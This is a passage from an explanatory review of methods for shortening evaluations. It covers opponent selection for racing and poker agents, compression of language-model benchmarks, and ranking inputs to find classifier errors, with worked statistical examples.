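| Minimax over target weights only | 43 and 6 | 4 | 28 and 1 | 4 |

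Morrill and colleagues regard this consistency as an advantage, because a test that changes with the reference models is harder to interpret and reproduce. But consistency isn't evidence of accuracy, since minimax over models only was slightly more consistent than RPOSST and less accurate. Any two splits also share most of their reference models, about 30 out of 37 on average, so a method has to be quite sensitive to the reference models to choose a different test each time.

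Miniaverage probably varies so much because many pairs have nearly the same average error, so swapping a few reference models changes which pair's is lowest. The largest error depends on only a few extreme models, which most splits include.

Neither of the two opponents would be enough alone. Models beat opponent 41 about half the time on average, so races against it divide the models evenly. Opponent 16 is weaker and helps to identify the worst models, which lose even to it. Five models beat opponent 16 in all 20 races, but their win rates against opponent 41 range from 25% to 100%. The last of the trained policies won 85% of its races against opponent 16 and none against opponent 41.

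Races against these opponents together show models 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest, the same three that stand out in races against all 46 opponents. Sony AI says that the shorter test came "without a loss of confidence from the deployment team". However, the agreement between the shorter and full tests is weaker evidence than the results for held-out models, because most of the 46 models were reference models in any given split. Model 1 is also a built-in driver in an overpowered car, so almost any test would rank it highly.

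If both opponents count equally, the margin for third place is one race in 40, with model 43 scoring 92.5% and two other models scoring 90%. For a policy that wins half its races, a score based on 40 races has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the full 920 races. The short test is useful for discarding weak policies, but developers choosing between the best few would need to race them more often against the same two opponents.

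### What the comparison isolates

Unlike minimax uniform, RPOSST can adjust the weights, and it minimizes the average error in the worst 1% of scenarios instead of the single largest error. In the poker experiments, only the weights can make a difference, because the two error measures are equal. Even if all 15 programs from 2017 were reference models, four sets of target weights would give just 60 equally likely scenarios. Each would have a probability above 1%, so the worst 1% would lie entirely within the worst scenario. RPOSST's big improvement on the 2017 data must therefore come from its adjustable weights, which is also how Morrill and colleagues explain it.

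The larger experiments hardly test CVaR either. In Gran Turismo with 20% of the models held out, 37 reference models give 148 scenarios, so the 1% tail contains the worst scenario and 48% of the second-worst. In the Racing Arrows experiment with 500 policies, 20 reference models give 80 scenarios, and CVaR again equals the largest error. Morrill and colleagues chose η = 1% to make RPOSST slightly less pessimistic than the minimax methods, but in many of their experiments it makes no difference. Whether η = 5% or 20% would produce better tests is an open question. A larger η would make the choice of test depend less on one unusual reference model but would also allow larger errors for models like it.

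In a one-case test, the only case gets all the weight. RPOSST, minimax uniform and iterative minimax must therefore choose the same opponent, apart from ties, whenever CVaR equals the largest error. This may partly explain why the methods differed less in one-case tests.

The benefit of guarding against bad scenarios is easier to isolate, because several baselines differ only in that respect. Minimax over models only and miniaverage both use equal weights and assume the same full test, so any difference between them comes from minimizing the largest error instead of the average. Minimax over models only also typically beat minimax over target weights only, so for these games, allowing for unusual models mattered more than allowing for changes in the target weights.

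That conclusion depends on the four sets of target weights in the experiment, which all order the opponents by the same measure of difficulty and differ only in how strongly they favor the hard ones. A designer who cared more about overtaking on corners might change the full scores in ways that none of the four sets represents. Morrill and colleagues also used the same four sets to choose the tests and to measure their errors. Their results therefore show how the tests work for new models, but not for target weights that the designers did not anticipate.

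The comparison also lacks a baseline that minimizes the average error with fully adjustable weights. If such a method did as well as RPOSST on the 2017 poker data, designers could benefit from adjustable weights without simulating an adversary. If it did worse on the hardest scenarios, that would be stronger evidence for RPOSST than its advantage over miniaverage, which lacks both an adversary and adjustable weights.

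The random splits make the held-out models fairly easy to represent, because nearly all the snapshots in Gran Turismo come from points 75 epochs apart in the same training run. A typical held-out snapshot has at least one immediate neighbour among the reference models about 97% of the time when 20% of the models are held out, and about two-thirds of the time when 60% are. Betten and colleagues deliberately made their two groups similar by ranking policies by reward and assigning them alternately to selection and evaluation. Holding out the latest snapshots, rather than random ones, would show whether a test built early in training still works at the end, which is closer to how developers would use it.

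### No random baseline

None of the five baselines chooses opponents at random. The experiments therefore show that RPOSST compares well with other ways of optimizing a test, but not how much any of these methods improves on picking two opponents at random.

The gain could be large for such short tests. The five-opponent example in Morrill and colleagues' poster has ten possible pairs of opponents. With equal weights, the pairs' largest errors range from 0.2 to 1.0 and average 0.58, so the best pair's largest error is about a third of the average for a random pair. But the example has only five models, and the comparison uses the same models to choose the test and to judge it. The advantage would probably shrink with new models.

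Comparing a method with random selection also requires choosing which random draw to use. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a fixed 5% or 10% of a set of coding tasks. They compared this selection with the best of several random methods, using the largest error in any run of the coding agents. Their method reduced that error by 4–11% compared with a typical random draw and by 38–46% compared with a draw at the 95th percentile, one worse than 95% of draws. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding an unlucky draw. Ling and colleagues also found, in other benchmarks, that most random subsets had small errors and a few had much larger ones.

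An unlucky random draw is a serious problem for a test that developers will reuse for months, because every later policy faces the same unrepresentative opponents. A useful comparison for RPOSST would therefore report the full range of errors for random pairs of opponents. This would require no new races, since the Gran Turismo result matrix already contains the results for all 1,035 pairs.

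## Selected subsets against random samples in language model benchmarks

The RPOSST experiments had no random baseline, but researchers who shorten language model benchmarks nearly always include one. They call this task benchmark compression or benchmark prediction, and they do it mainly to reduce costs. Running a single model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can take more than 4,000 hours of GPU time or over $10,000 in fees. Most compression methods are designed to keep the average error low, and only a few account for the worst errors or the worst models.

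### Three ways to shorten a benchmark

Much of this work follows the approach of *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 questions to estimate models' scores on MMLU. The full benchmark has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The paper's best method had an average error of under 2 percentage points on newly released models.

One approach treats two questions as close together if mostly the same earlier models got them right. A clustering algorithm then divides the pool into as many groups as the short test has questions. The evaluator keeps the question nearest the centre of each group and weights it by the group's size. If three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the pool and a new model gets only the question from the third group wrong, its estimated score is 80%. The estimate can be badly wrong for a model that specialises in one field, because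 questions that were equally hard for earlier models may not be equally hard for it.

Another approach fits a response model of the kind used in educational testing. The evaluator estimates a new model's abilities from its answers to the short test, then calculates its chance of answering every other question correctly. With 100 answers and 14,000 questions, these predictions make up more than 99% of the estimated score, so a poor response model does a lot of damage. Polo and colleagues therefore average this estimate with the weighted score on the selected questions, which gets a share of

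b² / (b² + s²/n)

Here b is the estimated bias of the response model, s² is the variance of results across questions, and n is the number of questions in the short test. If b is 3 percentage points and s² is 0.2, the weighted score gets 31% of the total weight with 100 questions and 82% with 1,000.

The third approach, regression, uses the reference models to learn a formula that predicts a model's full score from its results on the short test. The selected questions don't have to be representative, because the formula can correct for a selection that is too easy or too hard.

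### A random sample plus a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They used a random 75% of the models as reference models and estimated the scores of the rest with each method, using 50 questions. They then repeated the experiment with the weakest half of the models as reference models and estimated the scores of the strongest 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points for seven of the methods.

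| Method | How it picks the questions | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | At random | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression | At random | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression | Best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | Clustering | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | Clustering | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Response model mixed with weighted average | Clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
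| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | At random | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models resembled the reference models, a regression on random questions beat most of the methods that choose questions carefully. Choosing the best of 10,000 random samples reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. Clustering with a weighted average did no better than the plain average of a random sample. How the evaluator calculates the score therefore matters more here than the choice of questions.

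Zhang and colleagues also remark that plain random sampling beats every other method when it uses twice as many questions. Their averages don't support this, since 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points and 50 random questions plus a regression gave 2.9.

The regression needs many reference models. Zhang and colleagues had at least 63 per benchmark. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of tests for audio models, had only 12, and its regression agreed less well with the full scores than the plain average did. Scores on random samples of 200 cases already had a correlation of 0.96 with the full scores.

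### Models stronger than the reference models

The last column of the table matters more to developers, who usually want to test models that are better than their predecessors. The regression's error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, while the plain average was unaffected because it doesn't use reference models.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the reference models' full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-question sample has a standard error of about 7 points. A high score on the sample is then partly luck, so the best prediction for a similar model lies two-thirds of the way from 50% to its sample score. This reduces the typical error from 7 points to 6. But a new model with a true score of 80% will get about 80% on the sample, and the regression will lower the estimate to about 70%.

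Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, avoids this problem. It begins with the new model's average result on a random sample. A regression then learns to predict the new model's result on a question from the reference models' results on the same question. It learns from the sampled questions only, but it can make a prediction for every question in the pool. The estimated score is

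sample average + (average prediction over the pool − average prediction over the sample)

The part in brackets corrects for a sample that is easier or harder than the pool. Suppose a model gets 60% on the sample, and the predictions average 58% over the sample and 66% over the pool. The sample was 8 points too hard, so the correction adds 8 points and the estimate is 68%. If every prediction were 10 points too low, both averages would fall by 10 and the estimate would still be 68%. If the regression had learned nothing and gave every question the same prediction, the correction would be zero and the estimate would be the model's plain average on the sample.

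The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and the model's actual results. For a large pool, AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction of up to ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error by about 13%, close to the average improvement of 12.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured on stronger models. AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in that setting. With 200 questions instead of 50, the average improvement was only 2.3%.

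Bowyer and colleagues included AIPW in the experiment with weaker reference models described earlier. AIPW came first on all four of their measures of error and ranking, and the plain average of a random sample came second, with confidence intervals that overlapped AIPW's.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the reference models, based on how often they were right and wrong on the same questions, after allowing for chance. Apart from plain random sampling, nearly every method, including AIPW, had larger errors on less similar models. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, AIPW with 50 images had smaller errors on average than a random sample of 100, but the random sample was better for the least similar models. RPOSST's guarantee for new models has the same weakness, because it covers only mixtures of the reference models.

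### Which score gaps a short test can rank

An average error of 3 points doesn't show whether a test can distinguish two models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore finds the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which a short test ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. It uses four benchmarks, each with results from 366 to 470 models, up to 300 of which serve as reference models.

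Very short tests can reliably rank only models whose scores are far apart. With ten MMLU questions, two models had to score 20 points apart for a random sample to rank them reliably, and 12.5 points apart for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points generally did best at this size, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

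At about 250 questions, random samples did as well as the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could rank models about 2 points apart. One reason is that a random sample of this size leaves less error for careful selection to remove. Suppose two models disagree on 15% of questions and differ by 2 points overall. A random sample of 25 questions measures the difference with a standard error of 7.7 points and ranks the models correctly about 60% of the time. With 250 questions, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the ranking is correct about 80% of the time.

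The other reason is that Anchor Points improves slowly as tests get longer. When Yauney and colleagues used it to pick 1,000 questions from half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 47% of its clusters contained a single question. The largest 10% of clusters held half of all the questions, so each question picked from those clusters represented about 30 others on average.

A test can rank models well without estimating their scores well. With 100 MMLU-Pro questions, Anchor Points had larger score errors than a random sample but could rank models with closer scores. If a test overestimates two models by the same 5 points, the errors cancel when the models are compared.

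Developers often compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 models with about 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs scored within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. No 25-question test could reliably rank those pairs. With 1,000 questions, most methods still couldn't rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

The case for using past results is strongest when a test has only one or two questions per task. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts a model's score by comparing the content of its answers with other models' answers to similar questions. On 18 HELM tasks with one question each, the method had an average error of 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.29 for the model's plain score. With eight questions per task, the plain score was already more accurate,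 with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, though an ensemble reduced the error to 0.07.

### Setting the size instead of choosing the cases

If random samples are good enough above a certain size, an evaluator only has to find that size. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, do this with results from seven reference models:

1. The computer draws 10,000 random subsets of a given size.
2. For each subset, it records the largest test score error across the seven models.
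3. It takes the 95th percentile of those 10,000 largest errors.
4. It repeats this for larger sizes until one more step lowers the percentile by less than 1 point.

The evaluator then draws one random subset of the final size and keeps it for all later models. The 95th percentile is a VaR with η = 5%, taken over random draws of the test. MINCE uses a tail measure to find a size at which almost any subset is good enough, whereas RPOSST uses one to choose the cases.

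| Benchmark | Questions kept | Step between sizes | Largest error, reference models | Largest error, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 250 of 541 | 50 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 400 of 1,319 | 100 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 500 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The stopping rule doesn't limit the error, and its result depends heavily on the step size. Suppose the 95th percentile of the error is 100 × √(1/n − 1/N) points for n questions out of N. This curve gives exactly the sizes in the table for all three benchmarks, so the different step sizes may explain most of the difference between them. With steps of 100 instead of 500, the rule would stop at 400 questions for MMLU, where the 95th percentile is about 4.9 points instead of 2.4. An evaluator who wants a particular accuracy should set the largest acceptable error and choose the smallest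 size at which the 95th percentile is below it.

The 8.2-point error on IFEval came from Phi-4-mini after engineers compressed its weights to 4 bits to run it on a laptop chip. The uncompressed version, which was one of the reference models, had an error of 1.8 points. Taking the largest error across seven models gives little protection against a large error on an eighth that behaves differently, even if the eighth is a version of one of the seven.

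Random sampling did about as well as stratified sampling and clustering at the subset sizes MINCE selected, which agrees with Yauney and colleagues' results. Das and colleagues also report that MINCE's average error on MMLU was a twelfth of tinyBenchmarks', but MINCE used 1,500 questions and tinyBenchmarks used 100. Making a random sample 15 times larger would by itself reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its original value.

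### Selecting by content and selecting whole benchmarks

A new benchmark has no past results to learn from. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, select questions by their text instead. A language model converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers, so that the computer can measure how similar any two questions are. A method called facility location then picks the subset A that maximizes

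Σᵢ max over j in A of wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the similarity between questions i and j. Every question in the pool counts according to its closest match in the subset, so a second question on a topic that the subset already covers adds little.

The evaluation used 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks, with results from 18 recent models. With 80 questions, facility location estimated overall scores with an average error of 5.0% of the true score, compared with 8.4% for a random sample and 69% for the hardest questions. With 200 questions, the errors were 5.3% for facility location, 7.9% for a random sample and 68% for the hardest questions. A test made of the hardest cases is therefore a very poor way to estimate ordinary performance, and increasing it from 80 to 200 questions barely reduced the error.

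The random sample in this comparison may be a weak baseline. The overall score weights each benchmark equally, but MMLU-Pro contains a fifth of the questions. A simple random sample of 80 questions would therefore include about 16 from MMLU-Pro and none from many smaller benchmarks. The random sample's error also barely fell between 80 and 200 questions, whereas ordinary sampling error would have fallen by more than a third. A random sample stratified by benchmark would probably do better. The main version of facility location had this advantage because it measured similarity only within each benchmark, although a version without that restriction also beat the random sample.

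Earlier models' answers don't always help much in choosing test questions beyond what the question text provides. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) fitted Anchor Points to the answers of 33 models and tested it on 33 others. When the short test kept a fairly large share of the questions, Anchor Points did no better than methods that ignored the answers.

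Another way to save money is to run a few whole benchmarks and predict a model's scores on the others. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* also uses facility location to choose the benchmarks, treating the correlation between two benchmarks' scores as their similarity. "Submodular" means that each addition helps less as the selection grows. For facility location, adding whichever benchmark helps most at each step always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value. The table shows R², the share of variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. A negative value means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

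| Set of scores | Benchmarks run | Random choice | Facility location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 57 MMLU subjects | 5 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 5 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 49 benchmarks, two-thirds of scores missing | 1 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 49 benchmarks, two-thirds of scores missing | 5 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Selection helps most when the evaluator can run only one or two benchmarks. Across 11 sets of scores, facility location was significantly better than a random choice in 16 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. In the last set, too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations, and no method beat a random choice. For one method's selection of five benchmarks, the R² predicted from the estimated correlations was 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.09.

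Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report better results on a larger table of public scores, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Five benchmarks predicted the remaining scores with a median error of 3.9 points. Because they chose those benchmarks using the same table, their test on 27 newly released models is a better guide. In that test, predictions from five known scores had a median error of 4.8 points. Half of the errors were larger than that, and the median doesn't show how much larger. They caution that a benchmark with predictable scores can still be worth running, because it can show where a model fails.

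### Keeping high-risk models detectable

Few selection methods try to preserve evidence of failures. Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) try to do this in *MemRiskBench* for AI agents that remember information from earlier sessions. Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks, such as revealing one user's information to another or forgetting an instruction like "do not send". They ran five small language models on all the episodes.

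Their method picks 24 episodes, one at a time, to maximize the sum of how well the subset reproduces the full ranking of the five models, the share of risk types it covers, and the share of "high-risk" models it identifies. A model counts as high-risk if its pass rate is among the two lowest of the five. The tail here consists of the models that perform worst, whereas RPOSST's consists of the models whose performance a short test estimates least accurately.

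| Method, 24 episodes | Agreement with full ranking | Risk types covered | High-risk models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.73 | 94% | 60% |
| Random sample stratified by risk | 0.70 | 100% | 35% |
| Episodes on which the models disagree most | 0.975 | 100% | 100% |
| Risk-preserving selection | 0.975 | 100% | 100% |

The stratified sample shows that covering every risk type isn't enough to find the weakest models. But simply picking the episodes on which the models disagree most did as well as the new method on all three quantities. The comparison also favours both methods over random sampling, because both used results from the five models being ranked to choose the episodes.

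Defining the bottom two models as high-risk adds little to the ranking, since any subset that ranks the models correctly also identifies those two. The definition also doesn't depend on the kind of failure. Phi-3.5-mini broke the most "do not" instructions, three out of 24, but counts as low-risk because it passed the most episodes overall. According to the published pass counts, the second-weakest model passed 78 of 120 episodes and the third-weakest passed 81. That difference is too small to show that one model is riskier than the other, and a different set of episodes could easily reverse their order.

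Jiang, Yuan and Li tested the method only once on a model that had played no part in the selection, and they present the result as a check of the concept. They left out the smallest model and selected 24 episodes using the other four. The smallest model scored 81% on the subset, compared with 78% on the full benchmark. Twenty of the 24 episodes tested conflicting memories, and each of the other risks had only one episode. One of those risks was leaking information between users, where this model had failed 23 times out of 24.

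## Selecting cases on which models are likely to fail

A short test can estimate a model's overall score well and still leave out most of its failures. Engineers who want to fix those failures need a test that contains as many of them as possible. If they are testing one model, they have to predict which unlabelled inputs it will get wrong. A reusable test needs cases that many models will fail, including models that don't exist yet. In both situations the tail consists of test cases, whereas in RPOSST it consists of errors in models' scores.

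### Ranking inputs before anyone labels them

Suppose a company has an image classifier and 10,000 new photographs without labels. The classifier can process them all in seconds, but a person has to check each answer. If the classifier is 95% accurate, someone checking photographs in random order will find, on average, one error in every 20. Test prioritization ranks the photographs by how likely the classifier is to be wrong, so that people who can label only some of them find more errors.

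Most rankings use the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels. One of the best known is DeepGini, which scores each input as

1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random with those probabilities would differ. It is 0 when the classifier is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more labels.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | DeepGini score | Margin |
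|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

DeepGini puts photograph 3 first. A ranking by margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, puts photograph 2 first because the classifier gives cat and dog about the same probability. A ranking by the highest probability alone ties photographs 2 and 3. All three rankings share the weakness of placing a photograph near the end when the classifier gets it wrong with 99% confidence. Such a photograph has a DeepGini score of only about 0.02.

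Surprise measures instead compare the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training examples. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) takes the distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. If a photograph the network labels "cat" is 3 units from the nearest training cat, and that cat is 6 units from the nearest training example that isn't a cat, the DSA is 0.5. A photograph 9 units from the same cat would have a DSA of 1.5 and rank higher.

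Neuron coverage comes from software testing, where engineers check that their tests run every line of a program. For a neural network, it is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. An engineer can rank inputs by how many neurons each one activates, or repeatedly add the input that activates the most neurons not yet covered. Both methods favor inputs that cause unusual activity, but neither estimates whether the model's answer is wrong.

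### Measuring how early errors appear

The usual measure of a ranking is the average percentage of fault detection (APFD). For N inputs of which the model gets M wrong, it is

APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

If ten inputs include three errors, at positions 1, 2 and 5, the positions add up to 8 and the APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20, or 0.78. A perfect ranking puts the errors in the first three positions and scores 0.85. The worst ranking scores 0.15, and a random order averages 0.5.

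The highest possible APFD is 1 minus half the error rate, so scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable. A perfect ranking scores 0.995 if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but only 0.75 if it is wrong half the time. Some researchers therefore plot the number of errors found against the number of inputs checked, and report the area under this curve divided by the area for a perfect ranking, a ratio called RAUC. A perfect ranking always gets an RAUC of 1, but the average score of a random order now depends on the error rate. In the example with ten inputs, it is 0.61.

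### DuFP and 22 other rankings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that models make two kinds of error and that most rankings detect only one. Models can fail on ambiguous inputs, which lie between two classes, and on atypical inputs, which resemble little in the training data even though one class is clearly the closest match. The paper's method, DuFP, estimates how densely the training examples of each class are packed around a new input, then calculates a score for each kind of error.

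Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, and the classifier labels two photographs "cat". The first photograph has a density of 8 among cats and 4 among dogs. Its ambiguity score is the dog density divided by the cat density, or 0.5. The second photograph has densities of 0.08 among cats and 0.0008 among dogs, so its ambiguity score is 0.01. The atypicality score is one divided by the density for the predicted class, which is 0.125 for the first photograph and 12.5 for the second. DuFP puts both scores on a logarithmic scale, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and normally gives ambiguity 80% of the weight.

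Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other rankings in 18 settings, using three versions each of four image datasets and two text datasets. The first version was the original test set, the second had corruptions such as blur or typing errors, and the third was half adversarial inputs, which an attack algorithm had altered to make the model fail. DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 settings and the second highest in the other four. The table gives average APFDs, in per cent, for DuFP and three of the other rankings.

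| Ranking | Original | Corrupted | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 87.7 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepGini | 85.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Best surprise measure run in all 18 settings | 54.3 | 53.0 | 52.3 |
| Number of neurons activated | 48.9 | 51.3 | 53.8 |

DuFP's advantage over DeepGini is small except on adversarial inputs. DeepGini takes less than a tenth of a second per dataset and needs only the model's probabilities, whereas DuFP takes between 11 seconds and 19 minutes and needs the training data. Several recent, more complicated methods did no better on average than DeepGini and other simple uncertainty scores.

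Rankings based on neuron coverage did worst. Repeatedly adding the input that covers the most new neurons gave an APFD between 49% and 51% in every setting, which is what a random order would give. Results from ranking by the number of neurons activated varied more. This method scored between 25% and 29% on a set of encyclopedia entries, so it put most of the errors towards the end. But it scored higher than any other method on adversarial photographs of house numbers, perhaps because the attacks happened to activate rarely used neurons.

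Coverage did better on a task where the model predicts a number. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods, using tests of 50 to 200 inputs. In eight settings where a network predicted a car's steering angle, neuron coverage found an average of 66 large errors per test, compared with 38 for a random sample. DeepGini can't rank these inputs, because the network doesn't produce class probabilities.

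The two studies got different results for surprise measures, probably because they used them differently. In Li and colleagues' comparison, surprise measures were barely better than a random order. In Zhang and colleagues' 22 classification settings, tests of 125 inputs chosen with the surprise measure DSA exposed 105 errors on average, compared with 59 for DeepGini and 16 for a random sample. Zhang and colleagues picked the inputs with the highest surprise, while Li and colleagues tried to cover the whole range of surprise values, which brings in many unsurprising inputs early.

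Results vary between studies even when evaluators simply pick the most surprising inputs. On one set of film reviews, almost all the inputs Zhang and colleagues selected by DSA were ones the model got wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, used DSA to rank reviews from the same dataset with different classifiers and found it no better than DeepGini. DSA depends on which network layer's activity it uses, and that choice may explain some of the difference. An engineer with a few hundred labelled inputs can check which ranking works for a particular model before paying for thousands more labels.

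### Errors the model is sure about

Uncertainty scores rely on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps the most promising results, to produce some inputs that the model classified correctly with low confidence and others that it misclassified with high confidence. They added each kind to ordinary test sets and ran eight methods for finding errors.

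The uncertain but correct inputs reduced the methods' effectiveness by 52% on average, and the confident errors reduced it by 40%. The uncertain inputs use up the labelling budget on inputs the model already gets right. They also made the selected inputs less useful for repairing models. When Hu and colleagues retrained models on selections from these test sets, 55 of 80 became less accurate. The researchers produced these inputs deliberately, so the results show how badly the methods can fail but not how often such inputs occur in practice.

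Models can be confidently wrong on adversarial inputs. On three of Li and colleagues' image datasets, when half the inputs were adversarial, DeepGini's APFD was between 49% and 52%, about what a random order would score. DuFP scored 67%, 56% and 66% on the same inputs. Its atypicality score probably helps because an altered image can produce a confident answer while resembling few training examples of the predicted class.

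Liu and colleagues' method, NCIP, instead uses checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers often save during training. If the final model is 95% sure that a photograph shows a cat but an earlier checkpoint was only 40% sure, there is some reason to doubt the final confidence. NCIP averages the differences between the final model's probabilities and those from up to 30 checkpoints, then combines this average with the final model's margin, weighting the two equally.

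NCIP had the highest RAUC for 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and model, averaging 0.91 compared with 0.88 for both DeepGini and DSA and 0.56 for a random order. The improvement was largest for a small Transformer that classified film reviews, where NCIP scored 0.84 and DeepGini scored 0.73. On adversarial images, however, an older method did slightly better. Both it and NCIP use training history, so someone who has only the finished model can't use them.

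All of these methods were designed mainly for classifiers. Li and colleagues point out that DuFP can't be applied directly to systems that generate text, because there is no predicted class to check against the training data. Liu and colleagues tested NCIP on text generation using fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and OPT-125m, which are tiny by current standards. They counted an output as a failure if it shared too little wording with a reference text. NCIP was the best method for one model, with an RAUC of 0.71, and close to the best for the other, with an RAUC of 0.59.

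### Many errors from one fault

Finding more errors doesn't always reveal more problems, because many errors can share one cause. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognise boats by the water around them may mislabel hundreds of boats on trailers, and engineers would learn little from the hundredth. Researchers call the underlying cause a fault, although APFD (average percentage of faults detected) counts individual errors.

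Researchers can't observe a neural network's faults directly, so they group similar errors into clusters and treat each cluster as one fault. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for one film-review classifier, averaged over tests of 50, 100, 150 and 200 reviews.

| Method | Errors found | Clusters of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepGini | 68.5 | 2.0 |
| DSA | 123.0 | 2.0 |
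| DAT | 34.5 | 7.5 |

In this example, DSA found nearly six times as many errors as a random sample but only half as many clusters. DAT, which found the most clusters, splits its budget between the most uncertain of the reviews that resemble the training data and a random sample of those that don't. Across the 22 classification settings, DSA found the most clusters on average, so this example shows a risk rather than the usual result.

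Zhang and colleagues tested whether each cluster represents a distinct fault by retraining models on most of the errors in one cluster. Accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the rest of that cluster, depending on the dataset, and by 16 to 32 points on the other clusters. They conclude that each cluster does represent a distinct fault, but the gains on other clusters suggest that the separation is only partial. The test covered three clusters per dataset.

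*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) ranks new images to find distinct faults in a classifier. It is a simple statistical model that learns from the classifier's performance on its own training images. It uses uncertainty, distance to similar training images, and the concepts that a separate vision-language model recognises in each image. If 200 training images contain snow and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, snow has a failure ratio of 15%. A new image with several high-ratio concepts moves up the ranking.

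With a budget of 100 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CAFD found 75 distinct faults, compared with 68 for the next best method and 61 for DeepGini. The paper reports the difference between 75 and 68 as a 22% improvement because the 7 extra faults are 22% of the 32 by which the next best method fell short of 100. With 1,200 images, CAFD found 97% of the 319 faults in the test set and DeepGini found 92%. The comparison had no random baseline, which would have been useful because the random sample did so well on film reviews.

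The number of faults counted also depends on how a fault is defined. Liu and colleagues avoid clustering by treating each pair of true label and wrong label as one type of error, so mistaking a cat for a dog and mistaking a dog for a cat count as two types. Among 500 images selected from a dataset with 100 classes, NCIP found 374 types and DeepGini found 360. This definition is easy to apply, but it would merge two unrelated reasons for mistaking cats for dogs, and it would split the boat fault into several types if the classifier gave the boats different wrong labels.

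### Cases that defeat many policies

These rankings are specific to one model. Most tools for testing reinforcement learning policies have the same problem, because they search for situations in which one particular policy fails. Developers typically train many policies, and repeating the search for each takes a lot of computation. Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), by Betten and colleagues, filters the results of such searches to find cases that are hard for policies in general.

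Each test case is a saved game state together with a number that fixes all later random events, so a policy always gets the same result on it. A policy fails if it loses within ten steps. MPTCS scores each case by the share of selecting policies that fail it. It rejects cases that all the selecting policies fail, because these may be unsolvable, and keeps only the hardest remaining case in each group. With 15 selecting policies, the highest possible score for a case it keeps is therefore 14 out of 15, or 0.93.

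The groups, called niches, are the cells of a two-dimensional grid. A case's cell depends on how differently the policies played and on their confidence in their actions. This grouping stops the test from filling up with near-copies of the hardest situation.

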